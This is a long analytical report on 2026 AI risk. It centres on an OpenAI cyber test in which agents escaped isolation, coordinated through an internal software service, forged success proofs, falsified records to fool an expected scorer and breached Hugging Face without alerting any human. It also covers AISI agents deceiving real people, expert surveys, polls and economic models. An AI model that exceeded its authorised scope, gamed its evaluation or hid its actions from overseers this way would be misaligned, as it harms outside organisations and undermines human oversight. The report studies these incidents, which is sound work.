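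The attack grew out of a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and unintentionally gave some of them impossible tasks. Many of those agents came to realise this. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Those tasks accounted for 93% of the ones that agents later discussed with each other.

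OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. Agents that could not solve their tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages in an internal service that supplied them with software. About 1,200 agents eventually used the service to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. They assigned each other work, shared tools and developed rules for settling conflicts. Some risked failing their own tasks to obtain information for the others.

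Within hours the agents had worked out how to forge the proof of success. But they had read the published paper about ExploitGym, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents expected an automated scorer to examine their records and reject a forged answer. They spent days trying to defeat this scorer, which OpenAI had not installed. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, largely to learn how the scorer worked.

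The evidence about motives comes from the agents' written reasoning. In a sample of 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour, 97 cited getting information about the scorer, or access to it, as a reason for joining. This was the main reason for about 60, while roughly 30 were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' work. OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on the search for solutions, but in both accounts the agents were trying to pass a test.

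Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 worker processes on Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories. The company found no sign that they had altered the public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The damage was serious but smaller than some reports suggested. Investigators reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from this one intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), and the Daily Signal seems to have misread that figure as 17,000 cyberattacks.

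### What the agents wrote about the attack

The transcripts contradict Fortune's (2026) claim in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". One agent wrote that its user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra", and many others recognised that the attack lay outside their task. A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a proposal to email a researcher because that would be manipulating a real person. Such objections rarely changed what agents did. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

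None of the agents alerted a human. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found at most six agents that had considered it. They found little sign, however, that the agents were trying to deceive people. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, but the ones they found were small tests of a way to fool the automated scorer.

The investigation had considerable limits. It lasted six days, and OpenAI chose the period it covered. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from the text, although the investigators said that nothing important to their conclusions was removed without mention. They could not question the unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. Because they had far too much material to read, they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5%. They noticed no lies but said they might have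 missed some. The findings about motives are therefore less certain than the dates and the damage, which Hugging Face's own records help to confirm.

OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to training. Developers train such models by rewarding successful results, and some agents had earned rewards by cheating or by probing systems they should not have been in. Both behaviours became more common over the training runs that OpenAI reviewed. This seems to repeat what happened in the coin experiment, but in a much more capable system.

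### How long it took OpenAI to notice

OpenAI had warnings for almost two months before it connected its agents with the attack, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised. Its technical report gives the sequence:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym agents and advised that they did not need to stop the test.
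- On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the internal software service. They repaired it and resumed cyber tests on 7 July.
- On 17 July, after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.
- On 19 July, another alarm led staff to investigate agents inside OpenAI's systems. They found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files the next day.

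Hugging Face had already shut the agents out on 13 July. Before OpenAI understood what had happened, agents running on a different unreleased model used material the earlier ones had left behind to break into more of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

Within hours of making the connection, OpenAI staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and shut down hundreds of storage areas used for messages. By 25 July the company had stopped all work with the main model. Staff could have stopped the agents at any point, but did not recognise how serious the earlier warnings were.

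### Other incidents in 2026

AISI had its own incident between 25 and 28 July while testing seven models on two simulated networks. It did 122 runs in total, with internet access and some safeguards turned off. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. They created false identities and sent deceptive emails. AISI attributed the actions to "a few connected behaviors", so they should not be counted as 19 independent cases.

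The attempts failed and, as far as AISI knows, harmed nobody. AISI's technical paper, which Willison quoted on his weblog, does not establish how far Mythos 5 recognised that the people were real. The agents had instructions about which simulated networks to attack, but OpenAI noted that nobody had told them explicitly how they could use the open internet. A person with the same instructions would probably have known not to deceive strangers, so the lack of explicit instructions only partly explains the behaviour.

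Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations in badly configured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also probed US government websites, the Associated Press reported in September. These cases vary greatly in seriousness, and nobody can calculate how often agents misbehave from known incidents without also knowing how many agents behaved properly. The cases do show that the problem is not confined to one developer or one unusual model.

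AISI has also found models cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability. Some cheating, such as looking up an answer, is harmless. It becomes dangerous when a model can break into somebody else's system to get the answer, so evaluators need to assess ability and behaviour together.

### How much carries over to a catastrophe

None of these incidents caused mass harm or, as far as is known, came near the threshold for a catastrophe in California's law. They also didn't meet the definition of loss of control, because staff could regain control without much difficulty once they understood the problem. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's computers. A large group of them stopped at the same moment on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and the attack then faded.

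The case for concern is stronger when judged by what a loss of control would require. Bengio and colleagues, who finished collecting evidence in December 2025, judged that AI systems lacked the necessary abilities. Seven months later, agents escaped an environment built to hold them, organised themselves in the hundreds and kept working for days without human direction. They still had no demonstrated way to survive a determined shutdown, which is one of the main requirements. But OpenAI now tells other organisations to assume that attackers will use coordinated agents in the near future, and agents directed by an attacker would not need to disobey anyone to cause harm.

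The agents pursued a test score and showed no interest in power for its own sake, which is also reassuring, but only to a degree. In the sample of 100 agents, 66 gave a broader interest in credentials or shared infrastructure as one of their reasons for joining. Access to more systems helps with almost any goal, so an agent with a trivial goal may still accumulate it, and an agent with a longer assignment than passing a test would have more time to do so.

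OpenAI argues that the circumstances were exceptional. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks to measure the models' full ability. In a later experiment, agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise other systems when they ran with the instructions and software that accompany OpenAI's commercial products. Another model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These tests were preliminary and run by OpenAI itself, and assessing its safeguards was outside the independent investigators' remit. Still, the results give good reason to think that ordinary customers face much less danger than the July attack alone would suggest.

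Safeguards offer less protection inside the laboratories. Developers have to run their newest models before they know what those models can do, and they often switch off safeguards to find out. The most capable systems therefore spend their first months in the setting where the July incidents occurred. Safeguards can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models' filters could not distinguish the company's investigators from attackers, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

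### Is it a hoax?

In its narrow sense, Trump's claim that the robots will not be taking over means that machines will not seize control from people. Nothing in the tests or incidents suggests that such a takeover is under way, but they cannot rule one out in the future. The evidence on extinction remains indirect, because the risk depends on how much more capable AI becomes and whether developers learn to correct the behaviour they have already seen.

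The claim that AI's dangers are a "hoax" is false if it means that there is nothing to worry about. AI models can carry out long cyberattacks, some have attacked real organisations without being asked, and their developer took weeks to understand what they were doing. The evidence also suggests that nobody invented the danger, since Hugging Face reported the intrusion before it knew that OpenAI was involved, and a British government institute disclosed failures in its own tests. OpenAI's account includes alarms that its own staff had misjudged, a detail it is unlikely to have invented for publicity.

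An official could honestly reassure the public that the attacks of 2026 did limited damage, that people were able to stop the agents, and that the best trial in biology found no clear benefit to novices. But an honest official would also have to say that OpenAI did not learn its agents had attacked Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended.

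## What experts and the public believe

Governments can't work out from the tests and incidents of 2026 how likely a catastrophe is in 2035 or 2060, so they have to rely on judgement. The people best placed to judge disagree enormously. Some have put the chance that AI destroys humanity or its prospects at about one in a thousand, and others at more than a half. Surveys of such people show whether the fear is confined to a few activists and executives, though they don't measure the danger itself.

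### What AI researchers estimate

AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its fourth survey in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024, long before the attack on Hugging Face. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. It received 2,052 answers and kept 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

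The main question was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. A minority of researchers gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

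These figures include the chance that people survive but permanently lose any say over their affairs, as well as the chance that everyone dies. The main question set no deadline, so the answers can't be compared directly with forecasts for the next decade.

The researchers also disagree about what to do. Asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Far more of them, 72%, wanted to increase safety research. More worried about false information (83%) than about a powerful AI with badly set goals (46%). Portfolio also cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer. Someone can think a disaster has a one-in-ten chance and still worry more about problems that already exist.

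A small survey taken after the September warnings had similar results. The technology site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 30% thought it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third thought it somewhat plausible. Nearly half still expected AI's long-term effect to be good.

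### Who answers, and what they are asked

Only one in ten of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the survey overstates how worried researchers are as a whole. Suppose 35% of all researchers would put the risk at 10% or more, and they were twice as likely to reply as the rest. They would then make up 52% of respondents, almost exactly the share AI Impacts found.

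There is no proof that this happened. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which covers the 2023 round, checked for it and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. But the check could only use known characteristics, and the opinions about extinction of those who didn't reply are unknown. The bias could also run the other way. AI Impacts thinks its sample has too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less, and some of the most alarming estimates come from those companies.

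*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an extreme example of selection. The researchers asked people attending a Harvard University event on AI existential risk an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event, the median answer was around 50%, ten times the figure from AI researchers in 2023.

Wording matters about as much. In the 2023 survey, the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction varied from 38% to 51%, depending on how Grace and colleagues asked. In the 2024 round, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but even odds that every occupation would be automated only by 2098. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. Since the researchers' answers to nearly the same question were 56 years apart,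 they probably don't have a precise opinion about extinction, and it would be a mistake to treat 10% as much different from 5% or 15%.

The word "catastrophe" can also mislead. A study of 272 experts, announced on the Effective Altruism Forum as *New paper*, found that they gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes within five years, but a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count. Some critics object to the whole line of questioning. They argue in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that speculation about the far future distracts people from discrimination, loss of privacy and other harms that AI already causes.

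### Why forecasters and specialists disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute has studied people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events, whom it calls superforecasters. They have usually thought an AI catastrophe much less likely than AI specialists have. To find out why, the institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics in April and May 2023. Everyone in the worried group was a specialist, while nine of the sceptics were superforecasters.

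A group sceptical of AI risk and a group worried about it spent eight weeks reading, writing forecasts and arguing. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding did not explain their disagreement.

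The two groups also largely agreed about how capable AI would become. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that it would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow. The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that killing every human would be hard even for a very capable machine. The worried group reasoned from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. They also put more trust in long theoretical arguments, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future.

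The two groups nearly agreed about the risk over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would do humanity severe harm in that time, such as a large fall in population or well-being. So even the sceptics thought the danger was real, but they believed there was time to deal with it.

The study was very small, and its participants were deliberately selected. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded it, and people in the effective altruism movement had recommended the worried specialists, so they don't represent AI researchers in general. A good forecasting record over a year or two may also be weak evidence of skill at predicting events in 2100. The sceptics did, however, say that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds. One of the best tests was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy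 itself and avoid being shut down. The attack on Hugging Face was only partial evidence of this, because the agents never showed that they could survive outside OpenAI's computers.

The institute now runs a larger panel, which answered questions about catastrophe between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years, which today would mean about 800 million. The median expert's estimate depended heavily on how quickly AI improves:

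| Chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Slow progress here means that AI is only a capable assistant, and rapid progress means that it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030. The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters thought this more likely than experts did (70% against 62%), but they doubted that a serious accident would lead to the end of civilisation, partly because some expected one to make governments act.

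The panel also expects benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. Rapid progress might therefore save more than a million lives that year from these diseases alone, though it also multiplies the risk of catastrophe.

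*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of its experts' forecasts fell well short of warnings by the heads of AI companies about imminent superintelligence.

### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon was 27 and had spent three years training new models at OpenAI and Anthropic when he announced his resignation on 8 September. In his posts, he wrote that AI's developers sincerely thought it might kill everyone before 2030. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports his claim that this was "not a marketing stunt" and that senior people sounded calmer in the press than in private. He thought many at OpenAI did not grasp what was at stake. At Anthropic, he wrote, people understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence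 Could Kill Humans*.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic (work on making AI systems act as people intend), publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reported that the figure was Hubinger's own and not Anthropic's, and that he thought the risk from today's models was low. Retellings often left out both qualifications. He was worried about superintelligence, and said researchers had no plan for aligning it and were not clearly on track to find one.

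Others gave higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without naming a period, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown (*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026). Paul Christiano, who led safety work at the government's AI Safety Institute before it became CAISI, gave no number but saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026).

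These people are not a random sample, and journalists quoted the most frightening answers. But the people quoted know things about unreleased models that outside forecasters don't, and some are criticising their own employers. Their figures are best read as expressions of strong concern. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible, told the BBC that 10% within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", and also that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

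### The argument for an intelligence explosion

Much of the alarm rests on recursive self-improvement. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest recent case for taking it seriously. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, as well as economists, philosophers and a researcher at a conservative-leaning think tank.

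They begin with what companies report. By Anthropic's own measurements, AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026, and the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. If AI could do all of this work, a single developer's computers could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. These AI researchers would design better AI, which would do research even faster.

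Whether this loop speeds up or dies out depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Chan and colleagues describe the balance with a number, r, the "returns to research effort". In a simplified version, each doubling of all the research ever done makes AI software 2^r times as productive. The automated workforce grows by the same factor, so the next doubling takes

2 / 2^r

times as long as the last. If r is 1, every doubling takes equally long. If r is 0.7, each takes 23% longer than the one before and progress fades. If r is 1.2, each takes 13% less time, and if it is 1.9, each takes only about half as long.

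Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed AI progress, it would reach ten times today's pace within about 18 months.

Those are large conditions, and Chan and colleagues spend much of the paper on them. Researchers need computing power for experiments, and if the experiments have to grow in proportion to the models, the explosion doesn't happen. Training a large model can take three months, however skilled its designers are. Biology and other subjects that depend on slow physical experiments might lag well behind. Chan and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and ask first for more information. Almost all the relevant data is inside the companies, so they want governments to consider making companies report how far they have automated their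 research, which even someone who thinks an explosion unlikely could support.

### Those who think the alarm is mistaken

The most developed alternative comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products on it, and people adopting those products. Invention can be fast, but adoption depends on organisations, laws and habits, and is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. The economic evidence so far fits this well. Programmers write far more code than before, but companies release only somewhat more software.

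Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. A very capable system can do only what its access to money, machines and networks allows, and people decide how much access to give it. They therefore expect ordinary methods such as audits, restricted permissions and monitoring to keep AI under control. To limit misuse, they would rather strengthen the defences of hospitals, networks and laboratories than try to keep the technology in a few hands.

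The weak point in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is the assumption that people will control what AI can access. In July, OpenAI's agents took access that nobody had given them, and staff misread the alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this was poor engineering, which companies can correct as other industries have corrected theirs. That is a fair reply, but it makes safety depend on companies making those corrections. Their essay also argues for work on resilience, so it doesn't support an official who says there is nothing to work on. In a later article written with the team behind *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid catastrophe, they agreed that alignment was unsolved and that an AI able to do nearly all human work would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread soon. The two groups disagree mainly about whether that is likely.

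Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, doubts that the current approach can produce human-level intelligence. He argues that language models learn from text and lack the understanding of the physical world that planning requires, so making them larger won't be enough. If he is right, the frightening forecasts for this decade are wrong. But his argument doesn't cover the different kinds of system he wants to build, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need human-level intelligence. Jensen Huang's objection, that predictions of the end of the world are not grounded in science, is harder to assess, because no tested theory lets anyone calculate the risk or show that it is negligible.

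### Whether somebody manufactured the alarm

Trump and his allies have suggested that people who warn about AI's catastrophic risks benefit from those warnings. The charge has three versions, which require different evidence.

The first explanation is that fear is good advertising, because a product that might end the world must be powerful. This is somewhat plausible when a company announces that its own model is dangerous. But it explains Coxon's resignation poorly, since he told the public that neither of his employers was acting responsibly, and it doesn't explain why hundreds of academics with nothing to sell gave AI Impacts similar answers. Yeni Akit's *Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı* reported that Anthropic planned to warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks" when it sells shares to the public. The company may be sincere, or its lawyers may want to protect it from later lawsuits,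 but raising the share price seems an unlikely motive.

According to the second version, large companies want rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. The companies do have a real interest here. In Townhall, Joel Thayer, an adviser at the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, criticised AI companies for seeking an antitrust exemption so that they could cooperate on safety. Companies allowed to agree on a slower pace might also find it easier to agree on other things. Yet Thayer did not conclude that the danger was invented. He wrote that the companies should "stop racing toward recursive self-improvement" and work on curing disease. He also noted that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for a slower pace. Some of them may hope that regulation will help their employers, but a slowdown could also cost them a lot of money.

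The third is that Democrats stoked the panic for votes. They campaigned on AI regulation and won, but they could have exploited the fear without creating it. AI Impacts has been recording researchers' concern since 2016. The issue also didn't obviously favor Democrats, since few Americans in an October poll for the Associated Press thought either party had an advantage on AI.

People who offer reassurance also have interests. Huang sells the chips, and LeCun has founded a company to pursue his alternative to language models. Birnbaum (2026) reported in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* that the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had put tens of millions of dollars into the midterms to elect candidates friendly to AI and lobby for light regulation. Brockman was funding this effort the same year OpenAI's chief executive called for a slower pace,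 which makes a single coordinated plot hard to believe.

People's claims deserve less weight when they have an interest in making them. If a company would issue a warning whether or not it was true, the warning is not evidence of either danger or safety. Judging the danger then requires evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the speaker. There is much less of that evidence for extinction than for cyberattacks, so motives on both sides matter more in the debate over extinction. The most awkward criticism of the companies comes from people who share their fear. Irving argued that the companies use the problem of coordination as an excuse and could simply stop on their own.

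### What the public thinks

Americans were uneasy about AI before the events of 2026. In April 2025, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst found that 56% thought AI would threaten the future of humanity and 58% wanted strict regulation. Majorities in both parties supported regulation, though the researchers had expected a partisan divide (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025, *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*). In December 2025, 8 in 10 voters preferred developing AI carefully over developing it quickly to stay ahead of countries such as China (Fox News, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

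Opinion has since become more negative. In March 2026, 55% of respondents told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than a year earlier. Only 7% expected AI to increase job opportunities, as Trump had predicted it would two months before. AI experts are much more hopeful. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public.

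Several organisations polled people again after the September warnings. Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September, as The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reported. It found that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of this and 26% a moderate one. Thayer's article cites a poll in which 63% believed that AI "could destroy humanity". These three answers add up to 63%, so he was probably describing the same poll, but his wording suggests more alarm than many respondents expressed.

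He also mentions a September poll, without naming the pollster, in which most people, including Trump voters, wanted an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence. At almost the same time, CBS News and YouGov found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. The results are compatible because one question was about superintelligence and the other about AI as a whole. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Yet most wanted development to slow down, and wanted the government to restrict AI more than promote it.

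Two polls from October give more detail by party, one by AP-NORC in Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* and one by Ipsos in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Public First grouped people by their vote in 2024, and the others by party:

| Poll | Opinion | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
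| April 2025, Eichen and colleagues | AI will threaten humanity | 56% | 60% | 53% |
| April 2025, Eichen and colleagues | Government should regulate AI strictly | 58% | 66% | 54% |
| September 2026, The Blaze | Pause AI development | 48% | 58% | 44% |
| October 2026, Boston 25 News | AI is developing too fast | 64% | about 75% | about 50% |
| October 2026, The Pulse of NH | High risk of human extinction | 33% | 40% | 24% |
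| October 2026, The Pulse of NH | AI is bad for society | 57% | 63% | 47% |

About 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

People may not hold these opinions firmly. A third of Americans see a high risk of extinction, yet the public on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave only a 35% chance that AI would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage by 2050. People who say "high risk" to a pollster may mean that the subject frightens them.

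None of these polls can show whether official reassurance changes minds. That would take an experiment in which some people hear Trump's statements and others don't. Worry grew while the president was praising AI, though it might have grown faster without him. Republicans are calmer than Democrats in every row of the table. They may be following Trump's lead, or they may have viewed AI more favourably from the start. In April, before the "hoax" posts, 57% of Republicans who identified with Trump's MAGA movement already viewed AI favourably, compared with 43% of all voters, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*.

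### The argument from consent

Some critics would object to the government's attitude even if the risk were quite small. Doctors need a patient's agreement before they try a dangerous treatment, however good they think it is. Likewise, these critics argue, a government should not expose its people to a chance of mass death for the sake of growth when most of them say they want AI development to go more slowly.

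Taken literally, the principle is too strict, because no government could license an airport or a chemical plant if everyone at risk had to agree. In a democracy, people consent indirectly, by electing representatives to weigh such risks for them. But Trump said little about AI when he won in 2024, and the voters who gave Congress to the Democrats in 2026 were also angry about data centres, so neither election produced a clear mandate on catastrophic risk. The polls don't provide one either, since people want both slower development and a lead over China, which may be incompatible.

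Caution also imposes risks on people who haven't agreed to them. If rapid progress would prevent a million deaths a year from infectious disease, many of the people who would die because of a delay live in poor countries and have no vote in the United States. Most people who would die in an AI catastrophe have no vote there either. Unlike extinction, a delay can be ended if it proves to be a mistake, although that wouldn't help those who had already died.

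Half the researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something comparably bad, so expert opinion doesn't support dismissing the risk. Some of the public's fears do go well beyond what most experts believe, and a defender of the administration might also argue that leaders should use their own judgement, especially when the public is frightened and poorly informed. But if officials know something that makes the danger much smaller, they can publish it.

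Consent also depends on what people have heard. A patient who agrees to an operation after the surgeon has called its dangers a hoax has not consented to those dangers. A president could tell voters that he accepts a small chance of catastrophe to stay ahead of China, and that they can vote his party out if they disagree, but Trump has not asked Americans to accept any such risk.

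## Economic models that weigh growth against catastrophe

Several economists have tried to work out how large a chance of catastrophe it would be reasonable to accept in return for growth from AI. Their models show how much risk a given gain could justify, and which assumptions the answer depends on. They can't show how dangerous AI is, because the economist has to supply the danger as an assumption.

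### When to stop

The best-known model comes from *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), by the Stanford University economist Charles Jones. He assumes that AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate g for as long as society runs it, and that each year of running it carries a probability d of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years, T, to run it. If people survive, they keep the higher level of consumption permanently, with no further growth or danger.

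After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and the probability that humanity is still alive is e^(−dT). Let u(c) be the well-being, or utility, that a person gets from a year at consumption c, with death counting as zero. The best T is the one that makes

e^(−dT) × u(c)

as large as possible. One more year of AI raises consumption by g × c. Multiplying this by u′(c), the well-being that an extra dollar brings, gives the gain. The cost is a probability d of losing u(c) altogether. Society should carry on while the gain is larger than the cost, and stop when

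g × c × u′(c) = d × u(c)

which, rearranged, is

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / d

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is about 6 for the average American, since Jones values a year of life at around $250,000 and a year's consumption is around $40,000.

If g is 10% and d is 1%, g/d is 10. In the first year, AI adds 10% of a year's consumption. If a year of life is worth six years' consumption, a 1% chance of losing it is an expected loss of only 6%, so the risk is worth taking. As people get richer, however, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

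How long that takes depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure by relative risk aversion. If relative risk aversion is 1, utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The value of a year of life is then a constant plus the log of consumption. For that value to rise from 6 to 10, consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years. The chance of surviving those years is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so society would accept a 33% risk of extinction.

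The answer changes a great deal if relative risk aversion is 2. With today's consumption set at 1, utility is 7 − 1/c and the value of a year of life is 7c − 1. That value reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%, so society should stop after 4.5 years, having run a 4% risk. If risk aversion is 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, at a risk of 2%.

These figures depend on d being 1%. If d were 2%, g/d would be 5, already below 6, and society should never start. The highest d at which society should start is 10% divided by 6, or about 1.7% a year.

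The growth rate matters just as much. Jones deliberately chose an optimistic rate of 10%, five times the American average over the past 150 years. If AI added only 0.1% a year, roughly Daron Acemoglu's forecast, the highest tolerable risk would be about one in 6,000 a year. Systems that add so little may also be much less dangerous because, as Jones points out, AI seems most likely to threaten people in the futures where it makes them vastly richer.

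### Infinite wealth and longer lives

Stopping growth altogether is an unfair alternative to AI, because the economy would keep growing without it. Jones therefore built a second model, in which society either adopts AI once and for all or carries on growing at 2% a year. Adopting it brings a single, immediate risk of extinction. The table gives the largest risk worth taking:

| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and doubled life expectancy |
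|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the middle column, a moderately cautious society would accept only a 7.1% risk in exchange for infinite wealth, because well-being has a ceiling when risk aversion is above 1. If risk aversion is 2, an average American's well-being today is 6, and no amount of money could raise it above 7. Ordinary growth would deliver about half of that improvement anyway, once the future is discounted. Jones (2025) made the same point in slides from November 2025, writing "We do not need a 4th flat screen TV". He also wondered whether entrepreneurs are just not very risk averse.

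Poor people have more reason than rich people to risk a catastrophe for the sake of growth, because they are further from the ceiling on well-being and have less to lose. By this reasoning the United States, one of the world's richest countries, should be among the more cautious, but its government has presented wealth as the main reason to develop AI quickly.

Longer lives change the result because they don't run into the ceiling. Someone who would otherwise die of cancer has reason to accept more risk from an AI that might cure it. Jones assumes that 1% of people die each year and that AI might halve this, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200. To see most of the effect, suppose people discount the future by 1% a year for impatience and another 1% because they may have died. A constant yearly well-being of u is then worth u/0.02, or 50u. If mortality halves, it is worth u/0.015,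 or about 67u. Risking 50u for a chance at 67u makes sense as long as the chance of losing everything is below 25%.

This is the best argument in the economic literature for taking a large risk with AI. But it depends on AI making large cuts in death rates, and nobody has yet used AI to make even a small measurable cut in a national death rate. It also treats the choice as now or never. Jones acknowledges that he left out the possibility that society might do better to wait until research has made AI safer.

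Giving more weight to the distant future can lower or raise the tolerable risk of extinction, depending on whether AI reduces mortality. If AI brings only wealth, the tolerable risk shrinks towards zero as people give the future more weight, because extinction would destroy more. If AI also halves mortality, the tolerable risk can rise above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. Because the result depends so heavily on one medical assumption, it is useful mainly as a warning against confident answers.

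### How much to spend on safety

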